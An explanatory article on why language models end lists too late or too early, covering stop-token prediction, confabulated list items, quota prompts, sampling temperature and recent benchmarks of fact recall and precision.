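# How language models decide they have run out of true things to say

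## What happens at the end of a list

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it lists a drug's side effects or a director's films, its own output determines where the list ends. Models often continue after they run out of true items they can supply, and fill the rest of the list with plausible false ones. Most researchers call these hallucinations. A narrower term, confabulation, refers to a plausible false item or claim that a model produces when it lacks the knowledge. Models also make the opposite mistake and end a list when they could still add true items.

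In experiments with lists of known length, *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) gave models the prompt "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by a new line and the numeral 1. The rings have five colours: blue, yellow, black, green and red. A prompt like this, which names how many items to give whether or not that many exist, is a quota prompt.

After naming the five colours of the Olympic rings, a model can stop, start the list again, or change the subject, typically by opening a new list about something else. It can also invent a sixth colour, perhaps white, which is the colour of the flag behind the rings. A single answer can combine these outcomes. When asked for 25 planets of the solar system, one model listed the eight planets and then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which orbit the sun but are not planets. It then repeated the same few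 names until it reached 25, and began the whole list again.

### Stopping is a prediction

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The vocabulary includes a special stop token, also called an end-of-sequence token. The response is essentially complete when the software picks this token, according to the mathematical account in *Large Language Models* (2026).

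So the model has no separate switch for ending a text. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, describe a choice at every step between an ordinary token and the stop token, and the two compete for the same probability. A study of how models pick numbers, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), has a neat illustration. To find the probability that a model answers "1", it is not enough to take the probability that it writes a 1, because "17" also begins that way. One has to multiply by the probability that the model stops straight afterwards. The same goes for lists:

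P(exactly these five colours) = P(these five colours) × P(stop, given these five colours)

If the stop token has a probability of 0.3 after "red" and the line break that leads to item six has 0.7, greedy decoding always continues the list. Sampling ends it there 30% of the time, and if the probabilities stayed the same after every later item, the list would gain an average of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, extra items. The alternative to stopping is a line break and the numeral 6, both of which are very easy to predict from the pattern of the list. After the numeral, the most likely continuation is the name of a colour, whether or not a sixth colour exists.

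### Where the habit of stopping comes from

A base model has only learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. According to *Beyond Fixed Length* (2024), most developers of large models joined these documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of one fixed length, which is called packing. A token may mark the boundary between two documents, but it is rare and usually followed by another document. Ivgi and colleagues say that because their base models were trained on fixed-length sequences, the models did not emit the stop token and kept writing until they had used up their token budget.

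*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports a controlled test of the stop token. A base model was trained further on text in which stop tokens, about one token in a thousand, correctly marked the ends of documents. The training code left those tokens out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the model got no practice in predicting them. Its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. On 5,545 problems with a closed set of possible answers, 62.66% of the filtered outputs that began with the right answer ran on past it, and about 60% of those run-ons opened a new web document. Restoring the stop token to the loss, with everything else unchanged, cut the run-ons to 0.31% and raised the BBH score to 66.44. The share of outputs that began with the right answer hardly changed (69.25% before, 69.31%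 after). A model therefore learns to stop after an answer separately from learning to reach it, at least for short answers of this kind.

Base models can stop, but *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that they often put their stopping probability on a different token from their chat versions. At the ends of its answers to mathematics problems, a Qwen3 base model initially gave a probability of roughly 0.8 to the token that ends a document and about 10⁻¹¹ to the token that ends a conversational turn, which the chat version prefers. Software that checked only for the conversational token would record the base model as never stopping. In another model, K2-Horizon, most of the shift towards the conversational token came in the middle phase of training, before any instruction tuning.

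Instruction tuning is the later phase that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on pairs of prompts and responses. *VoidPadding* (2026) describes how each response ends with the stop token, so every example also demonstrates stopping. Google trained its *Gemma* (2024) models on conversations with an end-of-turn token after every turn.

Each training response ends where its writer ended it, and the writer may have known facts that the model hasn't learned. Yue and colleagues make this argument about models that describe images. If the training captions mention details too small for the model to detect, then training on each further word makes the model less likely to stop after describing everything it can detect. It learns to write descriptions as long as the captions and fills them out with objects that aren't in the image. A list of twelve facts presumably has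 the same effect on a model that can recall only seven of them.

### Too late and too early

Two numbers describe how good a list is. Precision is the share of the items given that are true. Recall is the share of the true items that the list includes. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. For the Olympic rings:

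| List | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, black, red | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| All five colours | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five, then white, orange and purple | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.77 |
| All five, then 20 false colours | 5/25 = 0.20 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.33 |

Stopping too late lowers a model's precision, and stopping too early lowers its recall. F1 alone can fail to distinguish these errors. The list of three colours and the list of eight get nearly the same score, although the first stops too early and the second too late.

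Recall is easy to compute for the rings because everyone agrees on the full list, but most subjects have no such list. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models for all the facts they knew about a given subject. It had to measure recall against statements drawn from Wikipedia and a sample of web pages, so true facts missing from those pages did not count toward recall.

Earlier research on the stop token documented both errors, stopping too early and continuing too long. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes work on translation models that stopped too early because they gave short outputs too much probability, and on image-description models that continued after covering everything relevant. One model can also make both errors. Giordano and Razniewski instructed the model to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned an empty list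 for 32 of 100 real people, but produced 213 statements about 22 of 100 things that do not exist.

An empty list is one form of abstention, which also includes declining to answer and saying that one does not know. It is correct when the question is about an invented person, but has a recall of zero when the person is real. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Graders create the same incentive when they count the true items in a list and ignore the false ones.

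A model could avoid many false items if it had a good estimate of its own reliability. A model is calibrated when its confidence, stated or internal, matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the items it gives 70% confidence are true. But calibration does not by itself produce good lists. A model might give 95% confidence to each of the five ring colours and 5% to white, be perfectly calibrated about both, and still write "white" because the prompt asked for 25 colours and the next line began with a 6.

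### Why the tail goes wrong

The tail of a list is whatever a model gives after the items it recalls reliably. A bad tail can have three different causes.

One reason models invent list items is that the user asked for more items than exist. If a user asks for 25 colours of the Olympic rings, even a model with perfect knowledge cannot meet the quota, and the sensible response is to give five and stop. Quotas cannot be the whole explanation, however, since Ivgi and colleagues still found invented items after they removed the number from their prompts.

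In other cases the true items exist, but the model's parametric knowledge (the facts it can produce from its trained weights, without search or supplied documents) does not include them. If a model had never learned that one of the Olympic rings is green, the best list it could give would have only four of the five colours.

A model may also leave out an item it knows because it fails to retrieve it. It might omit green from a list of the Olympic ring colors and yet correctly complete the sentence "The lower right-hand ring is". This makes it harder to say where a model's knowledge ends. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) draws one boundary around what a model gets right under every phrasing a tester tries, and a wider one around what it gets right under at least one possible phrasing. Green would fall between the two. For a list, the practical boundary is the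 limit of what the model can reliably recall, which is closer to the narrower one.

Failed retrieval appears to be common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know directly. These figures do not carry over directly to lists, because the questions each asked for a single fact and the test for knowing was strict, with one failed phrasing out of four enough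 to fail it. They do suggest that when a strong model seems to have run out of items, it has often encoded others that the prompt did not lead it to recall.

The three cases can look identical to the reader, who sees a false item where the list should have ended, but they call for different responses. If the prompt asks for more items than exist, the model should stop and say so. If the model doesn't know any more items, it should stop and warn that the list may be incomplete. If it knows more items but has failed to retrieve them, stopping at once loses true items that another phrasing or more thinking might have produced.

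To end a list in the right place, a model would need some internal trace of how much it has left to say, and it is not obvious that it has one. According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), a model that lists items in one pass has no principled criterion for completeness, even when all the items are in a document it has been given, so it misses some and repeats others. A model can also stop in the right place for the wrong reason. The networks in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), which were trained to predict the stop token, came to track the length of their output in their internal states. A model that ended most lists after five items, whatever the topic, would tend to stop correctly when listing the five Olympic rings but too early when listing the eight planets.

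There are two separate questions: does anything inside a model track when its knowledge runs out, and does that signal control when the model stops? A signal could mark the last true item quite accurately and still have no effect on the stop token. Researchers can test for an effect by altering the signal and checking whether the stopping point moves.

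## Controlled experiments with lists of known length

To see exactly where a list goes wrong, an experimenter needs questions with short, complete answer lists that nobody disputes. Ivgi and colleagues collected 95 such questions, including the one about the Olympic rings, and called the set TriviaFacts. They began with nearly 300 candidates, some of their own and some from conversations with ChatGPT, and rejected any with an uncertain answer list or with answers that go by many different names. They also kept only questions that any graduate student could at least partly answer, so that the models would have something to recall. No question has more than 15 answers according to the paper's main text, or more than 10 according to its appendix.

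Every prompt asked for 25 items, at least ten more than there were correct answers. Ivgi and colleagues set the number this high to push each model past the end of its knowledge and record what it did then, which they call its fallback behaviour.

Two other sets of questions varied how much there was to know. One is a sample of 100 questions from QAMPARI, an existing benchmark of list questions with answers from Wikipedia, such as which manga Ryoichi Ikegami drew. Its answer lists have gaps. Ikegami also drew *Spider-Man: The Manga*, which the list omits, so the scoring would treat that title as false. For the other set, FakeQAMPARI, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with a plausible name that belongs to nobody. Ikegami became "Haru Tanemura". These questions have no true answers, so a model should abstain. (The study also had models write biographies, which are long-form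 answers and not lists.)

The scoring labeled an item correct if it matched the answer list, repeated if the model had already given it, and hallucinated otherwise. The hallucinated label covers near misses as well as inventions, so Pluto counts as a hallucinated planet. The matching software ignored capitals, articles and punctuation, and accepted an item if its overlap with a listed answer reached an F1 of 0.55. Synonyms can fall below that threshold ("Southern Ocean" and "Antarctic Ocean" score 0.5 if overlap is counted in words), so the researchers tried to include them in the answer lists. When they checked a sample of outputs themselves, the automatic steps were right more than 95% of the time.

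The models date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the analysis concerns Pythia, a family of eight models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). EleutherAI trained all eight on the same text in the same way, so differences between them should come from size. The study also covered OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, as well as instruction-tuned versions of each family. The researchers left out the Llama 2 base model with 13 billion parameters because its output was so incoherent that they suspected a fault in the uploaded weights. Unless stated otherwise, they used greedy decoding.

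### Larger models repeat less and confabulate more

On TriviaFacts, larger Pythia models gave more true items, more confabulated items and fewer repeats than smaller ones. A small model typically named a few items and then repeated them until it reached 25. A larger one recalled more of the true answers and then added new, false names. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend, which also held on the QAMPARI questions.

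More training had a similar effect to more parameters. The developers of Pythia and OLMo saved copies of their models at many points during training, so Ivgi and colleagues could ask one model the same questions at different stages. After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself. Later copies gave more true items, but also more false ones.

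On average, instruction-tuned models also repeated themselves less and confabulated more than their base versions. The difference was small for Dolly, which is an instruction-tuned version of Pythia, and much larger for OLMo and Llama 2, which had more instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models were more likely than base models to produce a stop token before they reached 25 items.

The most striking results came from FakeQAMPARI, where the share of confabulated answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and the Pythia models never declined to answer. The larger models gave about twice as many different false answers, not twice as many false answers overall, because every answer about Haru Tanemura is false and the scoring counted repeats separately. In a list of 25, that would be a change from about four invented titles to about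 eight. This is still worse for readers, who will notice a title that appears six times but have no such warning about eight titles that appear once each.

### True items come first

Within a single list, true items nearly always came first, then confabulated ones, then repeats. The list of planets described earlier, for example, had eight planets, then five other bodies, then twelve repeats.

Ivgi and colleagues measured this with a number they call the ShiftScore. They labelled each correct item 3, each confabulated item 2 and each repeat 1, so that the labels never go up in a list that follows the expected order. The ShiftScore is the share of neighbouring pairs that fit. For a list of n items with labels f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, the formula that matches this description is:

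ShiftScore = (number of pairs where fᵢ₊₁ ≤ fᵢ) / (n − 1)

Both the first and current versions of the paper print the inequality reversed, as fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ. That formula would give its highest score to a list that started with repeats and ended with true items, so it is very probably a misprint.

The table shows the results of both formulas for the planets, for the same labels in reverse, and for a messier list, one model's attempt to name 25 halogens (a group of chemical elements). The model began with two wrong answers, caesium and neon, and then correctly gave fluorine, bromine and iodine. After two more wrong elements it named chlorine, which is correct, and it gave no correct answers after that.

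| List of 25 | Formula with ≤ | Formula as printed, with ≥ | Average if shuffled (either formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets: 8 correct, 5 false, 12 repeated | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The same labels in reverse | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Halogens: 4 correct, 15 false, 6 repeated | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Ivgi and colleagues compared the scores of the real lists with the scores expected from a random order, for 14 base models and three datasets. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸ in every case, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference.

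However, the test is weaker evidence for the direction of the order than the tiny p-values suggest. Two neighbours with the same label count as a fit under either formula, so any list with long runs of one label gets a high score. Even the reversed planets list, which starts with repeats, scores well above its shuffled average. The test's U statistic is a count of pairs and can never be negative, so the paper's observation that it was always positive adds little. The colour-coded plots, which show the label of every item in every list, are better evidence for the direction. In the plot for the largest Pythia model, almost all of the 95 lists run from correct to false to repeated items, and the plots for other models look similar.

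Part of that order is also true by definition. A repeat can't come first, because there is nothing yet to repeat, but a random shuffle will often put one there. Repeats would become more common toward the end even if a model just drew names at random, with replacement. With ten names, the second draw has a 10% chance of being a repeat, the tenth 61% and the twenty-fifth 92%. The informative part of the finding is that true items come before confabulated ones. A stricter test would leave the repeats where they are and shuffle only the correct and false labels.

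Gaps in QAMPARI's answer lists could exaggerate even this part of the order. The true answers missing from a list are probably the obscure ones, which a model is likely to give late, and the scoring counts them as false. TriviaFacts should largely avoid this problem because the researchers checked that its answer lists were complete.

Ivgi and colleagues attribute the order to growing uncertainty. On their account, a model that can't recall another fact invents one, and when it can no longer invent anything convincing, it repeats itself. A simpler process could also put true items first. Suppose a model ranks possible ring colours by probability, with the five true colours at the top and white in sixth place. Greedy decoding would list every true colour before the first false one, without the model having to detect that the true ones had run out. The choice of questions makes this more likely,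 because each has some very well-known answers that should rank high. Both explanations predict the same order, so the order can't show which is correct.

Whichever explanation is right, the order of the items affects how much stopping early helps. Because the false items gather at the end, a well-placed stop removes most of them and lowers recall only slightly. If they were spread evenly through the list, stopping sooner would remove true and false items in proportion, and precision would stay the same. The planets list has a perfect stopping point after Neptune, but the halogen list has no good one, since only three of its first five items and four of its first eight are true.

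Llama 3 70B was an exception in the study because it stopped earlier, but the items it gave had a similar error rate. If it had cut only false items from the end of its lists, its error rate would have been lower, so its earlier stopping point does not seem to have been more accurate. The user sees fewer false items mainly because the lists are shorter.

### Lists without a quota

Ivgi and colleagues also ran the experiment without the number in the prompt, so the one about the rings became "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repeats again fell, from 16.4 to 9.7, and the average number of confabulated items again rose, from 2.9 to 6.2. The models rarely changed the subject, although the new prompts allowed it.

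But these Pythia models were base models, which don't produce the stop token, so they could end a list only by starting something else. The experimenters' usual prompt also ended with a new line and the numeral 1, which encourages a model to add a second item after the first.

These models showed little tendency to stop once a list was finished. After listing 25 halogens, one model produced installation instructions and a software licence for a program about the periodic table. Another list, of the phases of human sleep, cycled through the same five items until it reached 25 and was followed by computer code containing the numbers 1 to 25. Ivgi and colleagues searched such continuations for passages copied from training data and found nothing longer than a few tokens except stock phrases.

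This makes it hard to interpret the rise from 2.9 to 6.2 as a failure to recognise when knowledge has run out, because a base model that did recognise it would still have had to write something. Instruction-tuned models are a fairer test because they can produce the stop token, and sometimes did. On average, they still confabulated more than base models, but the prompt in that comparison asked for 25 items. The most useful comparison would use models that can stop and vary only the number of items requested.

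*Padding to k* (2026) comes close to that, with more recent open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download). The models had to extract items from a document and return them in a format set by a schema, a formal description that software can check the output against. The schema could require at least one, three or five items. When the document held fewer than the minimum, most of the models padded the list to reach it. Showing them the minimum raised the share of lists with too many items from 34.5% to 55.4%.

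So the quota caused a good deal of the padding, but over a third of the lists were too long even without it. The models were also given the document, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the extra items. This failure differs from making up manga for an invented artist, though the resulting lists look much the same. The quota's effect also suggests that some of the false items in the older experiment came from following the prompt.

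In *Padding to k*, the easiest remedy to apply was telling the model that fewer items were fine. On average this cancelled the effect of the minimum, but the model also left out some true items. Other remedies did worse. When the software enforced the minimum but allowed "N/A" as an entry, half the lists still had padding. Returning a list to the model with the error message from the software's check made padding far more common, and having the model think before answering didn't help. Most public schemas that set a minimum for a list set it at one, so the usual risk is a single false item where the list should have been empty.

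### Asking models to stop

Ivgi and colleagues tried two ways of using prompts to prevent the failure. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers put three examples before each question. Each example was an easy list with its correct answers, followed by a change of topic. The change of topic gave the models a way to end a list without relying on the stop token.

Pythia and OLMo changed the subject slightly more often, but still confabulated more than seven items per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 did much better. They changed the subject often enough to leave up to 20 of the 25 places empty on average, though some of those lists may have been too short. The larger models still confabulated a greater share of their items than the smaller ones.

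A short list is weak evidence that a model knows when to stop. When the researchers read the output of Pythia-410M, a small model, they found that it nearly always wrote a list of about five facts, often with repeats, and then wrote the same list again indefinitely. It had copied the shape of the examples, which made it seem to have learned to change the subject remarkably well. The Llama models may have copied some of that shape too, and the number of empty places can't show how much. Giving the same model examples of different lengths would test whether its stopping point follows the examples or the number of answers it can recall.

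The researchers gave instruction-tuned models an added instruction to complete the list with "facts you are sure of" and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of these models confabulated more with the instruction than without it. Some stopped a little more often, while others filled even more of the list.

Ivgi and colleagues presume that the models were "sure" of their false items. If so, the instruction failed because it relied on the models' misplaced confidence. The wording could also explain the failure. The instruction began by telling the model to complete the list, and the researchers placed it before prompts that normally asked for 25 items. A model that gave most weight to those parts would write a longer list. The "fewer is fine" line in *Padding to k* worked better, perhaps because it addressed the number of items directly and didn't require the model to judge its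 own certainty. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including the age of the models and whether the answers were in the prompt.

From these tests, Ivgi and colleagues conclude that fallback behaviours are inherent to current pretrained models and unavoidable under uncertainty. That is hard to accept in full, because in their own tests three examples were enough to make a Llama 3 base model leave much of a list empty. At least part of the problem was therefore that the original prompt gave the model no obvious way to finish. When discussing the paper's limitations, they are more cautious and leave open whether further training could teach models not to confabulate.

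### Temperature changes what fills the tail

In everyday use, software usually samples instead of decoding greedily. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the more probable tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, these stay the same at T = 1 and become 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

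Ivgi and colleagues sampled five answers to each TriviaFacts question from the largest Pythia model at a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures produced fewer repeats, but more confabulated items and fewer true ones. The same happened with two smaller Pythia models and with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, taking as many as needed to reach a chosen total probability.

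Sampling explains both changes. Ivgi and colleagues point out that a model which copies each token of a loop with a probability of 0.99 will still leave the loop eventually. It has a 63% chance of leaving within 100 tokens. By then it has probably listed all the true items it knows, so a new item is likely to be false. Sampling also makes the model skip some true items near the start of the list. If the first token of a true item has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at T = 1 picks another token almost half the time.

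Raising the temperature therefore makes a list look better, because it ends in fewer repeats, but also makes it less accurate, because it ends in more false items. For a user who can delete duplicates automatically, these results favour a low temperature, which leaves more true items and fewer false ones. The differences between small and large models remained when the researchers repeated the main experiment at T = 0.5, so those differences don't depend on greedy decoding.

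More recent work by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) confirms part of this in open reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. These models often got stuck repeating the same text at low temperatures, and larger models looped less, as in the list experiments. But smaller models that had learned by imitating a larger one looped a lot even when the larger model rarely did. Pipis and colleagues therefore see errors in learning as a key cause, because the small model learns an imperfect copy of the behaviour it was trained on. This explanation differs from the idea that models fall back on repetition when their knowledge runs out, though both could apply to the same model.

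### The missing test on newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of the list experiment, or a similar test that records errors at each position, on models from 2025 or 2026. The largest model in the main Pythia comparison has 12 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, while the assistants people now use have had far more training and can generate reasoning before they answer.

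*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual list questions, found that thinking nearly eliminated lists with too few elements among the open-weight models it tested. This suggests that thinking makes models less likely to stop too early, but it doesn't show that they stop in the right place, because a longer list can still end with false items.

Some open questions about the original experiment could be answered without new models. Ivgi and colleagues have published their questions, the models' outputs and the code that produced them. Anyone could use the outputs to run the stricter test of order, with the repeats held in place. The code also records the five most probable tokens at every step. For the instruction-tuned models, those records would show whether the stop token was already nearly as probable as the token the model chose when the first false item appeared.

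## What current models leave out and what they invent

Prompts that ask for 25 items show what a model does after its knowledge runs out, but are a poor test of whether it would stop too soon. Newer benchmarks let models decide when to stop, or give them only a rough range, and they count both missing and false items. On these tests, most models omit far more true items than they include, and they still invent false ones.

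For their benchmark, BeQu, Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, leaving out very short articles. In September and October 2026, they asked 20 models for all the facts they knew about 500 of these subjects. The 20 did not include the strongest models available by then. Each fact had to be a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "Robbie Ryan, birth year, 1970". The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and an empty list for unfamiliar ones.

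To measure precision, a judging model compared each fact with the ten most relevant passages from the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. It labelled each fact supported, contradicted or undecided, and only supported facts counted. To measure recall, another model extracted facts from the same sources, and the judge decided whether the answer covered each one.

In an early run, models made both kinds of error about one building, the Donald L. Conner House. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only five facts and left out the architect, construction date and address, all of which Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and put the house in the wrong town.

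| Model | Facts per subject | Supported (precision) | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.2 | 82.7% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4 | 44.5% | 18.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9 | 70.9% | 2.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 58.2% | 5.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 67.1% | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 39.3% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 60.1 | 33.1% | 10.5% | 16.6% |

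None of the 20 models reached a recall of 35%, while the highest precision was 82.7%. No model did well on both. GPT-5 Nano had the best precision because it produced very little. Gemini 3 Flash had the best recall, but its precision was below 40%. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the models are limited mainly by how much they leave out. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, yet a third of its facts lacked support and its answers missed nearly three quarters of the reference facts.

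Across the 20 models, list length had almost no correlation with F1 (0.06). Gemini 3.1 Pro covered a quarter of the reference facts by listing 13 facts per subject, whereas Qwen 3.5 27B listed 60 per subject and covered a sixth.

### Unsupported facts and missing facts

The passages contradicted 4.7% of GPT-5.4's facts and left 28.2% undecided, so its precision of 67.1% does not mean that the other 32.9% were false. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, but the judge marked the fact as undecided because the passages mentioned only Kolkata. The judge was also fallible, agreeing with human raters on 83% of a small sample.

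The sources are incomplete as well. For 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski enlarged the collection from 20 web pages to as many as 200, and estimated that the original pages held 41% of the information in the larger set. Using more pages would raise precision, because they would support some of the undecided facts. It would probably lower recall, because they would also add many obscure facts to the reference.

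But treating every undecided fact as true would be just as wrong. A web page about a cinematographer can contradict a wrong birth year, but hardly any page would contradict an invented prize, because pages don't list the prizes that people never won. Counting only contradicted facts therefore misses a lot of confabulation, while counting every unsupported fact exaggerates it. If the judge's labels are right, between 4.7% and 32.9% of GPT-5.4's facts are false.

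Saeed and Razniewski (2026) ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale in *LLMPEDIA*. They had three models write encyclopedias from memory, about 1.3 million articles in total. Each model started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles for the links in its earlier ones. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's claims, outside evidence supported 68.4%, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided.

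Saeed and Razniewski call GPT-5-mini's main failure "silence, not error". They use "silence" to mean a lack of evidence for or against a claim, not that the model stopped early. They did not count the facts the model left out, and they point out that omitting a fact does not prove the model lacks it.

Saeed and Razniewski's results show that the share of claims the evidence neither supports nor refutes grows as subjects become more obscure. The evidence supported 94.0% of claims about subjects one link away from the first article, but only 56.0% for subjects six links away. The refuted share never rose above 2%. At one point they attribute this pattern to true but obscure knowledge that the evidence doesn't cover. Elsewhere they write that the evidence isn't enough to distinguish such knowledge from plausible hallucination, which is the safer reading.

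Their method extends that of GPTKB, a 2025 project by Yujia Hu and colleagues that also supplied the prompt for BeQu. GPTKB asked a model for facts about one subject, then about each new name in its answers, and so on. A later version holds 100 million facts about six million subjects. In principle, continuing until nothing new comes up would measure everything a model knows. But LLMpedia's run ended while many articles still had links that the model had not followed, so the encyclopedia's size reflects the length of the run. In this kind of search, a model may also link to something that doesn't exist and then write an article about it.

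When scoring recall in BeQu, the judge sometimes accepted only near-exact wording. It rejected a description of the Ramal de Braga as a railway line because the reference called it a branch line. The prompt also encouraged short lists for obscure subjects, and ten facts about a village can hardly cover a Wikipedia article and 20 web pages. GPT-5.4's recall of 26% therefore doesn't measure how much it knew and left unsaid. Cases where the same model gives more facts under different conditions are better evidence of early stopping.

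### Longer lists from the same model

Giordano and Razniewski tried two ways to get more facts from a model. In one test, they varied the number of facts the prompt suggested, from 5–10 up to 100–200 for popular subjects and from one up to 10–20 for less popular ones. In the other, they varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

| Model and setting | Facts per subject | Supported | Contradicted | Recall |
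|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, smallest request | 11.4 | 65.9% | 7.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4, largest request | 26.0 | 55.1% | 6.8% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, smallest request | 11.3 | 55.6% | 11.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, largest request | 56.1 | 32.1% | 6.9% | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low effort | 11.0 | 70.8% | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 23.3 | 54.2% | 5.0% | 30.6% |

Every one of these models could give more supported facts than it gave at first, so stopping when it did had lowered its recall. The additional facts were less reliable, though. Multiplying the length of the lists by their precision gives a rough estimate that 47% of GPT-5.4's additional facts were supported, compared with 39% of Claude's and 26% of DeepSeek's. The estimate is rough because the precision figures give every subject equal weight, however many facts the model listed. GPT-5.4's longer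 list may well be worth having for a reader who can check each fact, but DeepSeek's adds about three unsupported facts for each supported one.

Almost all of the fall in precision on the longer lists came from undecided facts, and the share of contradicted facts didn't grow. This could mean that the models moved on to true details that few web pages mention, or to inventions that no web page contradicts. The number of contradicted facts did rise because the lists were longer, roughly doubling for GPT-5.4 and Claude and tripling for DeepSeek.

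Asking GPT-5.4 for more facts soon stopped having an effect. Its recall had already reached 27.9% when the prompt suggested 33–66 facts for popular subjects, and precision stayed between 52% and 55% beyond that point. Llama 4 Scout gave between four and eight facts per subject however many were requested. Giordano and Razniewski describe the models as having "hardwired operating points", which a request for more or fewer facts can shift only a little.

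More effort changed both how often Claude answered and how much it wrote. It returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects with low effort and for 15 with high effort. When it did answer, its lists averaged about 13 facts with low effort and 24 with high effort. Some of the fall in precision probably came from the 75 or so subjects it had declined at low effort, which are likely the ones it knew least about. Giordano and Razniewski say that effort made Claude more willing to assert what it knew. Thinking may also have helped it retrieve facts, as it did in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, and the benchmark can't separate these explanations.

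Effort changed the F1 scores of the other two models in this test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by less than 0.03. The wording of the request mattered more for some models. When Giordano and Razniewski replaced their prompt with an older one called LMCRAWL, Llama 4 Scout's recall doubled from 6.4% to 12.8%, while its precision fell only from 43.1% to 37.2%. The model had mostly been stopping early, so its original recall understated how many facts it could produce.

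A comparison of OpenAI's models over time supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision in the series, 86%, but its recall was only 17%, well below that of both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 probably left out more of the facts it had learned, since OpenAI's models are unlikely to have lost a large part of their knowledge in one version and regained it soon after.

### Subjects that do not exist

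To test for invention directly, Giordano and Razniewski added 100 made-up subjects, among them the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of these subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43, and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

When DeepSeek and Llama wrote about made-up subjects, their lists were on average no shorter than their lists for real ones. DeepSeek averaged 45 facts for each made-up subject it wrote about and 37 for each subject in a set of 1,000 real ones, although a few very long lists could account for much of its average for made-up subjects. Llama averaged about seven facts for made-up subjects and six for real ones. GPT-5.4 did better, with about ten for made-up subjects and 20 for real ones.

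In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models on all or part of a set of 62,411 invented terms and names. They recombined pieces of real ones to make new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Octave of Florian", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens. They counted any response as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

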